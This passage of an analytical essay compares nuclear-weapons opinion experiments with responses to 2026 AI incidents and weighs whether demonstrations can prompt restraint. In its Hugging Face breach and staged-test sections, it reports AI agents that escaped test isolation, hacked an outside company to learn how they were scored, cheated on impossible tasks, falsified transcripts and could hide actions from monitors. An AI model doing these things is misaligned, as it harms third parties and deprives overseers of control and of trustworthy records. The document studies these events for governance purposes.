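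Reliance on fictitious scenarios seriously limits these findings. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) complain that such scenarios lack real political stakes and context, so their own experiment used Donald Trump's actual remarks about nuclear weapons during the 2016 election campaign. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a series of experiments, begun in 2019, that used variations of the Iran story. It concludes that there is no general human approach to nuclear weapons in war, and that much depends on context, how people think and personal quirks. The figure of 60 per cent therefore comes from responses to one particular story and should not be treated as a fixed measure of American willingness to use nuclear weapons.

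Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, got quite different answers by offering more options. In January 2023 they showed 1,046 American adults ten pairs of possible strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory, in a conflict where both countries were fighting Japan. Each strike randomly combined one of six kinds of weapon, a 65 or 95 per cent chance of success, and "some", "many" or "a massive amount" of deaths. Researchers can use this method, called a conjoint experiment, to estimate how much each feature matters while holding the others constant.

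The number of deaths mattered most, but people also had strong preferences about the type of weapon. With deaths and the chance of success held constant, they preferred cyberattacks, followed by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and, last, nuclear weapons. They chose a nuclear strike over a randomly selected alternative only 32.7 per cent of the time. When a nuclear strike was likely to succeed and a non-nuclear one had more moderate odds, 76 per cent chose the non-nuclear strike. People in the 2013 experiment had preferred the more effective nuclear strike. Allison and colleagues think the longer list of weapons may explain part of the difference.

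This looks rather like Schelling's line between nuclear weapons and everything else. It is less clear whether people needed Hiroshima to draw it. Biological weapons ranked second from last, below chemical weapons, even though the gas attacks of the First World War are notorious and few Americans could name a massacre committed with germs. That suggests people can recoil from a kind of weapon without remembering its victims. But Allison and colleagues suspect that memories of the coronavirus pandemic may have influenced the ranking. If so, the public did learn to fear germs from real deaths, though not from deaths in war.

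### Large numbers and single victims

In the Iran story, twenty times as many deaths made no statistically significant difference, while in the conjoint experiment deaths mattered more than anything else. The most likely explanation is that people who saw pairs of strikes could compare a massive death toll with a smaller one. People who read a single story saw only the figure of two million, and had no reference point for how much worse to feel about it than about 100,000. The Iran story also set foreign deaths against American ones, which the conjoint experiment's choice between two strikes on a factory did not.

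Allison and colleagues deliberately left out exact figures, partly because precise casualty numbers can produce "psychic numbing", psychologists' term for the failure of emotion to grow in proportion to the number of victims. People can easily imagine one person in pain but not 100,000, so the larger figure may produce a weaker emotion.

In a well-known 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic let people give part of a small payment to charity. Those who read about one hungry girl in Mali gave about twice as much as those who read statistics about millions of hungry people, and adding the statistics to the girl's story reduced donations. The finding is now less secure, because Maier, Wong and Feldman later repeated the experiment with about a thousand people and found no such advantage for the single girl. Still, it could explain why Hersey's six survivors may have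 made a lasting impression on readers who had known the death toll for a year.

Koch and Wells (2019), in *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don’t Understand the Consequences?*, come closest to testing this on nuclear weapons, because they described injuries instead of giving death tolls. With the polling firm YouGov, they asked Americans to choose between nuclear and conventional bombs for an attack on an enemy country that was trying to build nuclear weapons. One group read nothing about the aftermath. Another read about the damage to buildings and the surrounding environment, roughly what witnesses to a demonstration on an island could have reported. A third read what each kind of attack would do to civilians.

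Of those who read about the civilians, 14 per cent chose the nuclear strike, compared with 22 per cent of those who did not. The information made a much bigger difference when Koch and Wells asked whether people would approve if the president chose a nuclear strike. Approval was 67 per cent without the information and 35 per cent with it. War Prevention Initiative notes in its summary of Koch and Wells's 2021 article that people were more likely to support a nuclear attack if the decision was the president's rather than their own. People seem to defer to a president until they learn what the strike would do to civilians.

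Some respondents who chose the bomb did so out of misplaced kindness. One wrote that they would rather people did not suffer, as they might after a cruise missile attack. Koch and Wells say it is a common misconception that nuclear weapons kill quickly, even painlessly. General Groves had encouraged this belief in November 1945, when he told a Senate committee that exposure to radiation was a pleasant way to die. More than seventy years later, many Americans knew that the bomb had destroyed two cities but not what it had done to the survivors. Knowing about the deaths had not taught them this, but a few paragraphs describing the injuries changed many answers.

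After a demonstration, doctors could have written similar paragraphs about burns and blast wounds, using measurements taken on the island to predict them, and the pigs that died after the Bikini tests gave some warning of radiation sickness. Koch and Wells's respondents also read about an attack that had not happened, but they had good reason to believe the descriptions because other people had suffered such injuries. A government that wanted to keep its options open could have dismissed a doctor's forecast as speculation much more easily than a hospital full of patients.

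Revulsion was only part of the effect. According to the War Prevention Initiative, the vivid information reduced support for using nuclear weapons on both moral and self-interested grounds. Mentioning the risk of nuclear retaliation also reduced support. People who had only watched a film of a test could still have worked out what such a bomb would do to Chicago.

The experiment used written descriptions, so it didn't measure how much more effect photographs, a survivor's testimony or a virtual-reality reconstruction would have. The participants also already knew about Hiroshima, as did the guests at Bikini. A closer test of the Chicago proposal would be to invent a weapon, tell some respondents that its makers had set it off on an empty island, and tell others that it had destroyed a town, but none of these researchers did that.

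### Other countries, and people in government

Most of the evidence is American. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments elsewhere, which show that answers vary with the country and the enemy. One found less support for nuclear use among the British public than among Americans, the French and Israelis. Another found low support among Japanese, South Koreans and Americans alike for nuclear strikes on North Korea, even in retaliation. But Joshua Schwartz found Americans surprisingly supportive of nuclear strikes by allies and partners. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reused the Iran scenario and lowered support for the saturation bombing of a city by reminding people of the ethical and legal norms against attacking civilians, without describing any victims.

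The public doesn't decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and public surveys may understate restraint among the people who do. According to Smetana and colleagues, earlier research has found officials and politicians strongly averse to using nuclear weapons even when a strike would bring major military advantages. But officials and politicians also listen to the public. Smetana and colleagues asked 103 members of the British parliament, 420 American government employees and 406 British ones to imagine that they were their country's national security adviser.

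In the main scenario, Iran had attacked American or British bases with chemical weapons, killing about 4,700 American or British troops and 6,100 local civilians. About half the advisers read that 81 per cent of the public would support a nuclear response. The others read that 81 per cent would oppose one, except for some government employees who saw no poll and whose answers generally fell in between. The table shows how many said they were likely to advise a nuclear strike.

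| Who gave the advice | Public opposed | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| American government employees | 34% | 57% |
| British government employees | 26% | 42% |
| British members of parliament | 19% | 35% |

The result for the members of parliament narrowly missed statistical significance, probably because the sample was small. In a second scenario, in which North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, public opinion made only 9 to 11 points' difference, and this was statistically significant only among the British employees. Advisers seem to pay less attention to what voters think about using nuclear weapons once another country has used them.

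In Koch and Wells's experiment, a description of civilian suffering cut approval of a president's strike by 32 points. In Smetana and colleagues' experiment, a swing in public opinion of at least 62 points, from 81 per cent in favour to 81 per cent against, moved the advisers by 16 to 23 points. If advisers responded in proportion, a 32-point swing would move them by about 8 to 12 points. This estimate is crude because the scenarios differ and nobody has shown that the response is proportional. It suggests that vivid evidence could influence a government through its voters, but would affect the government much less than the voters.

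Findings from government employees who took an online survey also may not apply to leaders such as Eisenhower and Dulles. More fundamentally, Goddard and Larkin argue that this whole body of work has theoretical flaws that limit what we can learn from it about the past and future of non-use. They may be too harsh, but the experiments study individuals one at a time, and much of what restrained presidents in the 1950s came from their relations with others, such as an ally's likely anger or an enemy's likely response.

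### Warnings about AI

As with the atomic bomb in June 1945, researchers can describe an AI catastrophe but can't point to a city destroyed by one. Experiments on AI warnings therefore avoid a problem with experiments on nuclear weapons, where everybody already knows about Hiroshima. However, most people have seen a fictional AI catastrophe in *The Terminator*.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in America and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a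 five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the effect was statistically doubtful. In every group, people remained more worried about immediate harms than about existential risk.

A quarter of a point is a small change, but it came from only five headlines. A full talk had a larger effect on some people. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a talk at Harvard on the argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. It rose by 12 points among those who had heard only a little about the subject, while none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates.

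There are good reasons to discount this. Soares gave the talk, the audience had chosen to come, and there was no control group. After listening to a speaker for an hour, people may also give the answer he wants. Kestin and Soares asked again right after the event, and Hoes and Gilardi describe no later follow-up, so we don't know what either group thought a month later.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and report that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. They think people engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own experience. As campaigners who want the public to demand regulation, they have reason to want the right answer, but they are also promoting a strategy.

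In a footnote, Trippenbach and colleagues address an awkward case, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which influenced opinion and policy even though the nuclear war it depicted had not happened. They reply that nuclear war was not really abstract, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Wellerstein made much the same point. But Trippenbach and colleagues add that many millions more people had lived through the Second World War, with its firebombed cities across Europe and Asia. If that experience gave the film its force, viewers might have understood it nearly as well if America had only demonstrated the bomb.

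Messages can also reduce the demand for rules. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested messages about AI's effect on the environment on a representative sample of 2,142 Americans, and the positive ones lowered support for regulation. Opponents of restraint would probably counter a frightening demonstration with positive messages of their own.

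### Imagined harm and a real incident

If people respond to harm that touches their own lives, perhaps they can imagine it instead of suffering it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system to help people imagine such harm. It asks people about their circumstances, writes the beginning of a story in which a disaster disrupts their lives, and offers suggestions as they continue it. In one experiment Americans wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut training grants, and in another they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. The researchers compared them with people who read a professionally written story on the same subject, and with others who used the system to write about something unrelated.

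They measured how close the risk felt and how much people supported policies to deal with it. The effects below are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

| Effect of writing one's own story | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite attack (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
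| Policy support, against reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.54 would put the average writer ahead of about 70 per cent of the readers in support for protecting satellites. That is a large change for a disaster none of them had experienced. The figure for science funding is only about 56 per cent. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected the satellite effect to be larger because the subject divides people less. They had also changed the questions between the two experiments, so part of the gap may come from better measurement.

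The science-funding readers saw a story about a girl whose cancer had been cured by a new therapy. Writing about oneself made the issue feel closer than reading about her did, so asking readers to imagine themselves as victims may persuade them more than a story about a sympathetic individual. In the science experiment, attitudes changed mainly among people who knew little about the subject, just as newcomers changed their views most at the Harvard talk. Officials who have read the briefings are probably harder to persuade. Neither topic was AI risk, and most people can picture a broken satnav more easily than a machine that escapes human control.

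A real incident might make that easier to picture. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that a messaging firm held with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August. The first script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Most people in the groups had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and the firm reports "a sizable persuasive effect".

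The firm gives no figures for that effect and had no control group. It also changed the script in other ways, admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction and replacing the claim that AI made people dumber with the claim that it was dehumanising them. No controlled experiment seems to have tested yet how people react to an AI incident, or whether they react differently when told that researchers staged dangerous behaviour than when told that it happened by accident.

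Nobody died at Hugging Face, so if Engagious is right, a real event without deaths can persuade people whom expert warnings did not. But persuasion may not change much, because people in the same groups already supported all six proposed policies in the first round, before anyone had told them about Hugging Face. They did so whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.

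## What demonstrations and limited incidents have changed in AI

Companies and governments also had to respond to the breach of Hugging Face, and their actions are better evidence than what people said in a focus group. In 2026 they also saw researchers stage tests in which AI systems broke out of supposedly secure computers, and developers announce capabilities they thought too dangerous to release in full. Nobody is known to have died as a result, so these cases give some idea of how much restraint is possible while the worst dangers are still forecasts.

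A response matters more if it is binding and lasts. It must also come after the event that prompted it, and some measures that look like responses to the breach predate it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, using tens of thousands of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack that began on 11 July on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

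METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, traced much of this to test tasks that were accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but found reasons to join in.

The intruders gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and could have changed its private source code, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public models or datasets. On 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, it disclosed the attack and said it had notified law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's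 chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. People who study AI risk often call an event like this a warning shot, meaning an unplanned incident that does real but small harm.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists two earlier, milder warnings. In May, the company's agents communicated with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July they compromised an internal system and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

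This gives some support to the view that evidence without a victim gets ignored. For about two months the trouble stayed mostly inside OpenAI, and the company changed too little to prevent the breach. It changed a good deal within days once another company had been attacked and gone to the police. But warning signs are much easier to recognise afterwards. Overlooking one is also different from understanding it and deciding to carry on, and OpenAI seems to have done some of both.

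Outsiders know this much because OpenAI let investigators in. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on its premises. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report, although METR says the report notes any important removals. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at roughly $400,000. It also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked for much deeper access in such cases, including complete records and the ability to run the models involved.

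One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". METR's findings give some reason to take that seriously. Agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated. The changes were all small, but agents better at falsifying transcripts could leave investigators with a much less reliable record of the next incident.

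### OpenAI's pauses

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored code execution in a more secure form fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a further slowdown. For two weeks the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI later said it started that run on 28 August.

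OpenAI says that the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the pauses were short, and the company alone decided when they ended. The safeguards it introduced may matter more. OpenAI now automatically monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. If a model appears to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models themselves. A company is unlikely to devote that much computing power to monitoring purely for show, though OpenAI could drop it at any time.

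OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the breach, and early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be extremely good at hacking. It is therefore hard to say how much of the slowdown the breach caused. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 already required safeguards during the development of any model that reached Critical, its most dangerous level, so OpenAI would probably have slowed some work on Astra even if nobody had broken into Hugging Face. The halt right after the breach is easier to attribute to the breach, because OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra only on 7 August. Either reason could have caused the two-week pause, or both might have been needed.

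The August safeguards failed in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then the July breach looked like part of a wider problem. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents after reviewing its models' activity since July.

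An eleven-day pause spent finding and closing security holes may make people safer than six months in which nothing changes. But OpenAI was repairing its research systems so it could keep training more capable models, and neither pause limited how capable those models could become.

### Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI added that Astra had taken no part in the breach of Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

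OpenAI's own preliminary tests were enough to prompt this, without anyone outside the company being harmed. Franck and colleagues had wanted America to be able to tell the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use", and OpenAI's announcement is about as close as an AI company has come to saying that. But OpenAI did not hold the model back for long. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level and began releasing it to selected organisations two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. The version on general release refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said that it would limit the full capability to a small group of testers.

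OpenAI paused work to meet its own security rules, and many of Astra's training and testing jobs were still paused on 18 August. Calling a product dangerously powerful may also advertise it, but OpenAI had written those rules 16 months earlier, before they required any sacrifice, and it followed the part about slowing down even when that meant stopping profitable work. Agreeing on a rule in advance seems to have made it easier to act on test results alone. But the rule is weaker than a law. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees the framework, subject to oversight by a board committee, and the company has said that it will revise the framework.

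OpenAI gave up rather more in late September, when it shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI acted on this behaviour before any customer had used the model, but the news came about a week after the September escape, so the tests may not have been the only reason.

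### The encryption warning

In the most recent case of developers disclosing a dangerous capability but withholding it, almost nobody outside a few companies and agencies knows what the capability is. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, said that leading AI companies had told it of "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some encryption now in use. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reported the announcement the next day.

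A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that unreleased versions of Claude had found a new theoretical method for attacking mathematical problems that some encryption depends on. The company said nobody could currently use the method in a practical attack. But unpublished results from OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the NSA's warning, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

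OpenAI, Anthropic and Google responded quickly in a joint statement with Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Microsoft and Oracle. The companies backed the government's advice to move to newer encryption standards, which are designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who could reveal little: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." The NSA and two other government bodies said that the recent advances did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat.

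Here, rival companies and a government agreed within days about a danger that had not yet hurt anyone, but they didn't have to agree on much. The NSA had already been urging organisations to upgrade because of quantum computers, and American and British officials had set a target of early 2031. The discoveries made this existing policy more urgent. The policy also involves improving defences, which is easier to accept than giving something up, and the advice does not bind private companies.

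A second reported response would be a real restriction. Faisal relays a *New York Times* report that, some weeks before the public warning, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies have confirmed this. If the report is true, evidence shared only within a few offices stopped research that no public campaign had mentioned. The NSA would also have had its own reason to ask, because it collects foreign intelligence and would presumably want to be the first to know about any new way of breaking codes.

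Secrecy makes such a disclosure safe but also hard for others to judge. Prince could be convinced because somebody briefed him, but everyone else has to trust the companies and the NSA. Foreign governments have little reason to do so.

### Tests staged to find weaknesses

During the September pause, OpenAI arranged a demonstration for its own engineers. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it found no easy route to the internet that would also have let the agents hide from its monitors.

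The engineers repaired the flaws before training resumed. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. They released one months later because the danger had been demonstrated and OpenAI had told them about it.

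In a pilot review published on 22 October, METR and Redwood Research also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but they had not verified this.

These tests led to fixes quickly, and with no victims, because the people who saw the results could fix the problem themselves and had good reason to. Brotli's developers lost nothing by releasing a safer version, and OpenAI needed the repairs to resume training. To limit the technology, a government would have to impose costs on companies that don't want them. These tests don't show that a staged escape can persuade a government to do that.

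A staged test is also harmless only if the researchers can contain it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in one.

### Measures in Washington and Illinois

Governments started to act before the breach. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government could examine the most advanced models before their public release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the order as an apparent reaction to the cybersecurity risks of such models. Illinois signed its law on AI audits on 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began and ten days before anyone announced it. The earlier trouble inside OpenAI was not yet public either, so the breach can't explain the Illinois law.

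| Public measure | Date in 2026 | Breach already public? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential order on reviewing models before release | June | No | Voluntary for companies |
| Illinois audit law | 6 July | No | State law |
| US-China channel for AI incidents | Late September | Yes | An agreement to set one up |
| White House accord | 29 September | Yes | None |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | Yes | A federal coordinating body |

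The only new law in the table predates the breach. Legislatures are slow, so laws responding to it may still come, but in the first months afterward the White House moved towards asking less of the companies. Crowell & Moring write that it "apparently went in the other direction" from the June order.

The main result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence), which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September. In the one-page accord, the companies promise to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no provision for formal enforcement.

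The wording suggests that the signatories had recent incidents in mind, since the monitoring is meant to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems. At the time, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. On 3 December administration officials met the companies again and set deadlines. Each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The deadlines make broken promises easier to notice, but none had arrived by early December, and the accord still provided no penalty for missing one.

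The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has more power over the companies. It is investigating several of them for possibly unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and produce documents, and presents the investigation as part of the pressure that followed the summer's breaches. The dates make this doubtful too, because the news site Axios reported in September that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The breach may have widened the investigation or made it more urgent, but probably didn't start it.

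The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also wary of new rules. He has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for regulation that would shut out competitors. He is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. The group is considering whether existing liability law could hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing, and is due to report within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

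### Appeals from inside the industry

AI company employees asked for a slower pace of AI development in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did so in an essay published on 12 September. Neither was binding, but Amodei's essay led to a promise from Anthropic to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match this. METR's six days at OpenAI that summer had been a small version of the same arrangement.

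The essay's other proposals, for coordination across the industry and between countries, needed other people's agreement. A company that slows down first has to trust its rivals to follow, which is the same problem Gromyko and Baruch had in 1946. The White House has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, the most obvious way to make every American company slow down together. Trump has said he prefers "tremendous self-policing".

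### An incident channel with China

In late September, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits.

The breach of Hugging Face and similar incidents probably helped make the US-China talks possible, since out-of-control agents had become a prominent worry by then. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche describes how such a channel might work. If one country's AI agents broke into important systems in the other, its government would need some way to assure the other that the attack was not deliberate. Leaders in both countries could easily imagine this after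 a summer in which an American company's agents had attacked an outside company without being told to. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in America's lead also gives him more room to approve the talks.

When the leaders met again in November, it was still unclear what would count as an incident or who would answer at each end. The channel is also for use after something has gone wrong, and it doesn't limit what either country can build. Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

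At the November meeting in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump used the occasion to oppose global regulation of AI. Three days before the meeting, the American government had tightened its restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, and China had objected. The meeting took place four months after the breach and seven weeks after OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models.

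## How far the 1945 case carries over to AI

People were drawing lessons about AI from the atomic bomb long before any AI agent broke into another company's computers. Most of them studied the failure of international control and hardly considered whether a demonstration could have replaced the bombing. Their work is still relevant to that question, because frightening governments helps only if they can then reach an agreement.

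### Lessons that AI writers take from the bomb

In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, published a study of Leo Szilard by Katja Grace. Szilard had a reputation for foreseeing a dangerous technology years ahead and reducing the risk. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Grace wanted to check whether he deserved it and whether his case held any lessons for AI. His record is mixed. He lobbied the American government to start a bomb programme in 1939, and failed to stop it from using the bomb on Japan in 1945.

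Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis studied how Szilard and other Manhattan Project scientists failed to influence decisions about the bomb. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, is not fully convinced by their strongest conclusion, that the only reliable way to affect a decision is to be the person who makes it, but accepts that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they deal with. Franck, for example, had to leave the Franck Report with an assistant in Washington. Researchers who perfect an AI test but neglect the officials who should see it could easily end up in the same position.

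*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) makes the most detailed comparison with AI. It finds that proposals that would normally look naive can become official policy when a technology is spectacular enough and people feel that ordinary politics has failed. Its main example is an American committee's plan of March 1946, which Baruch then made harsher. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the committee's success to fear of atomic war, the experience of the Second World War, America's new influence and the scientists' campaigning. Of these, only the fear depended much on Hiroshima. AI researchers can campaign too, and staged tests might frighten some people, but today's governments have not recently emerged from a world war.

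The support was also fragile. It fell after news of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946, and by mid-1947 Oppenheimer, who had largely drafted the committee's plan, wanted America to withdraw from the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe think international control faced so many obstacles that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved it. A more impressive demonstration presumably would not have either.

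Some writers therefore recommend less ambitious controls. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency, a much weaker body that began work in 1957. The campaign group ControlAI blames the Baruch Plan's failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. But its *Cold War to Code War* also cites as encouraging the SALT agreements of the 1970s, in which Washington and Moscow limited their long-range missiles despite being bitter rivals. By then, nobody had died in a nuclear attack since 1945, though the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both governments.

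Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and governance, makes a more hopeful argument in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He lists dozens of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, including Teller's planned 10-gigaton bomb, radioactive "death dust", and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. He thinks we underestimate restraint because we remember the failures of arms control and largely forget the weapons that nobody built.

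However, Maas admits that the motives are hard to separate. Some projects looked too expensive or unworkable, and he finds genuine concern about risks, treaties or public opinion in only a few cases. He also says that AI mostly lacks the features that made restraint easier: a long development time, no profitable uses along the way, and ownership by a single institution. AI companies compete with one another and sell each new model while they develop the next.

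### Whether anyone would recognise a warning

In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, argues that no event would make it generally acceptable to act on the approach of human-level AI. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when they began to cough. Students on their own reacted 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10 per cent. Yudkowsky thinks people were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but people act on it because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

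Yudkowsky predicted that signs of advanced AI would always be like the smoke, open to argument until it was too late. Part of this no longer holds. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly calling for a slower pace, so the subject was hardly embarrassing any more. But people still disagreed about what the breach of Hugging Face meant, and the White House continued to reject sweeping legislation. Yudkowsky's argument also suggests an advantage of the Chicago plan that its supporters rarely mention. If all the allied governments had watched the same explosion, each would have known that the others had seen it. Officials who receive separate secret briefings, as with the encryption discoveries, can't be as sure of what others know.

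Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, doubted that even mass deaths would be enough. Early in 2021 he urged people in his circle to treat the coronavirus pandemic as practice for AI and try to persuade governments to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He reported in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) that they had achieved approximately nothing. He argued that only a handful of researchers wanted to continue the experiments, while enormous economic forces favour AI, so governments that could not restrain the researchers were unlikely to restrain AI companies.

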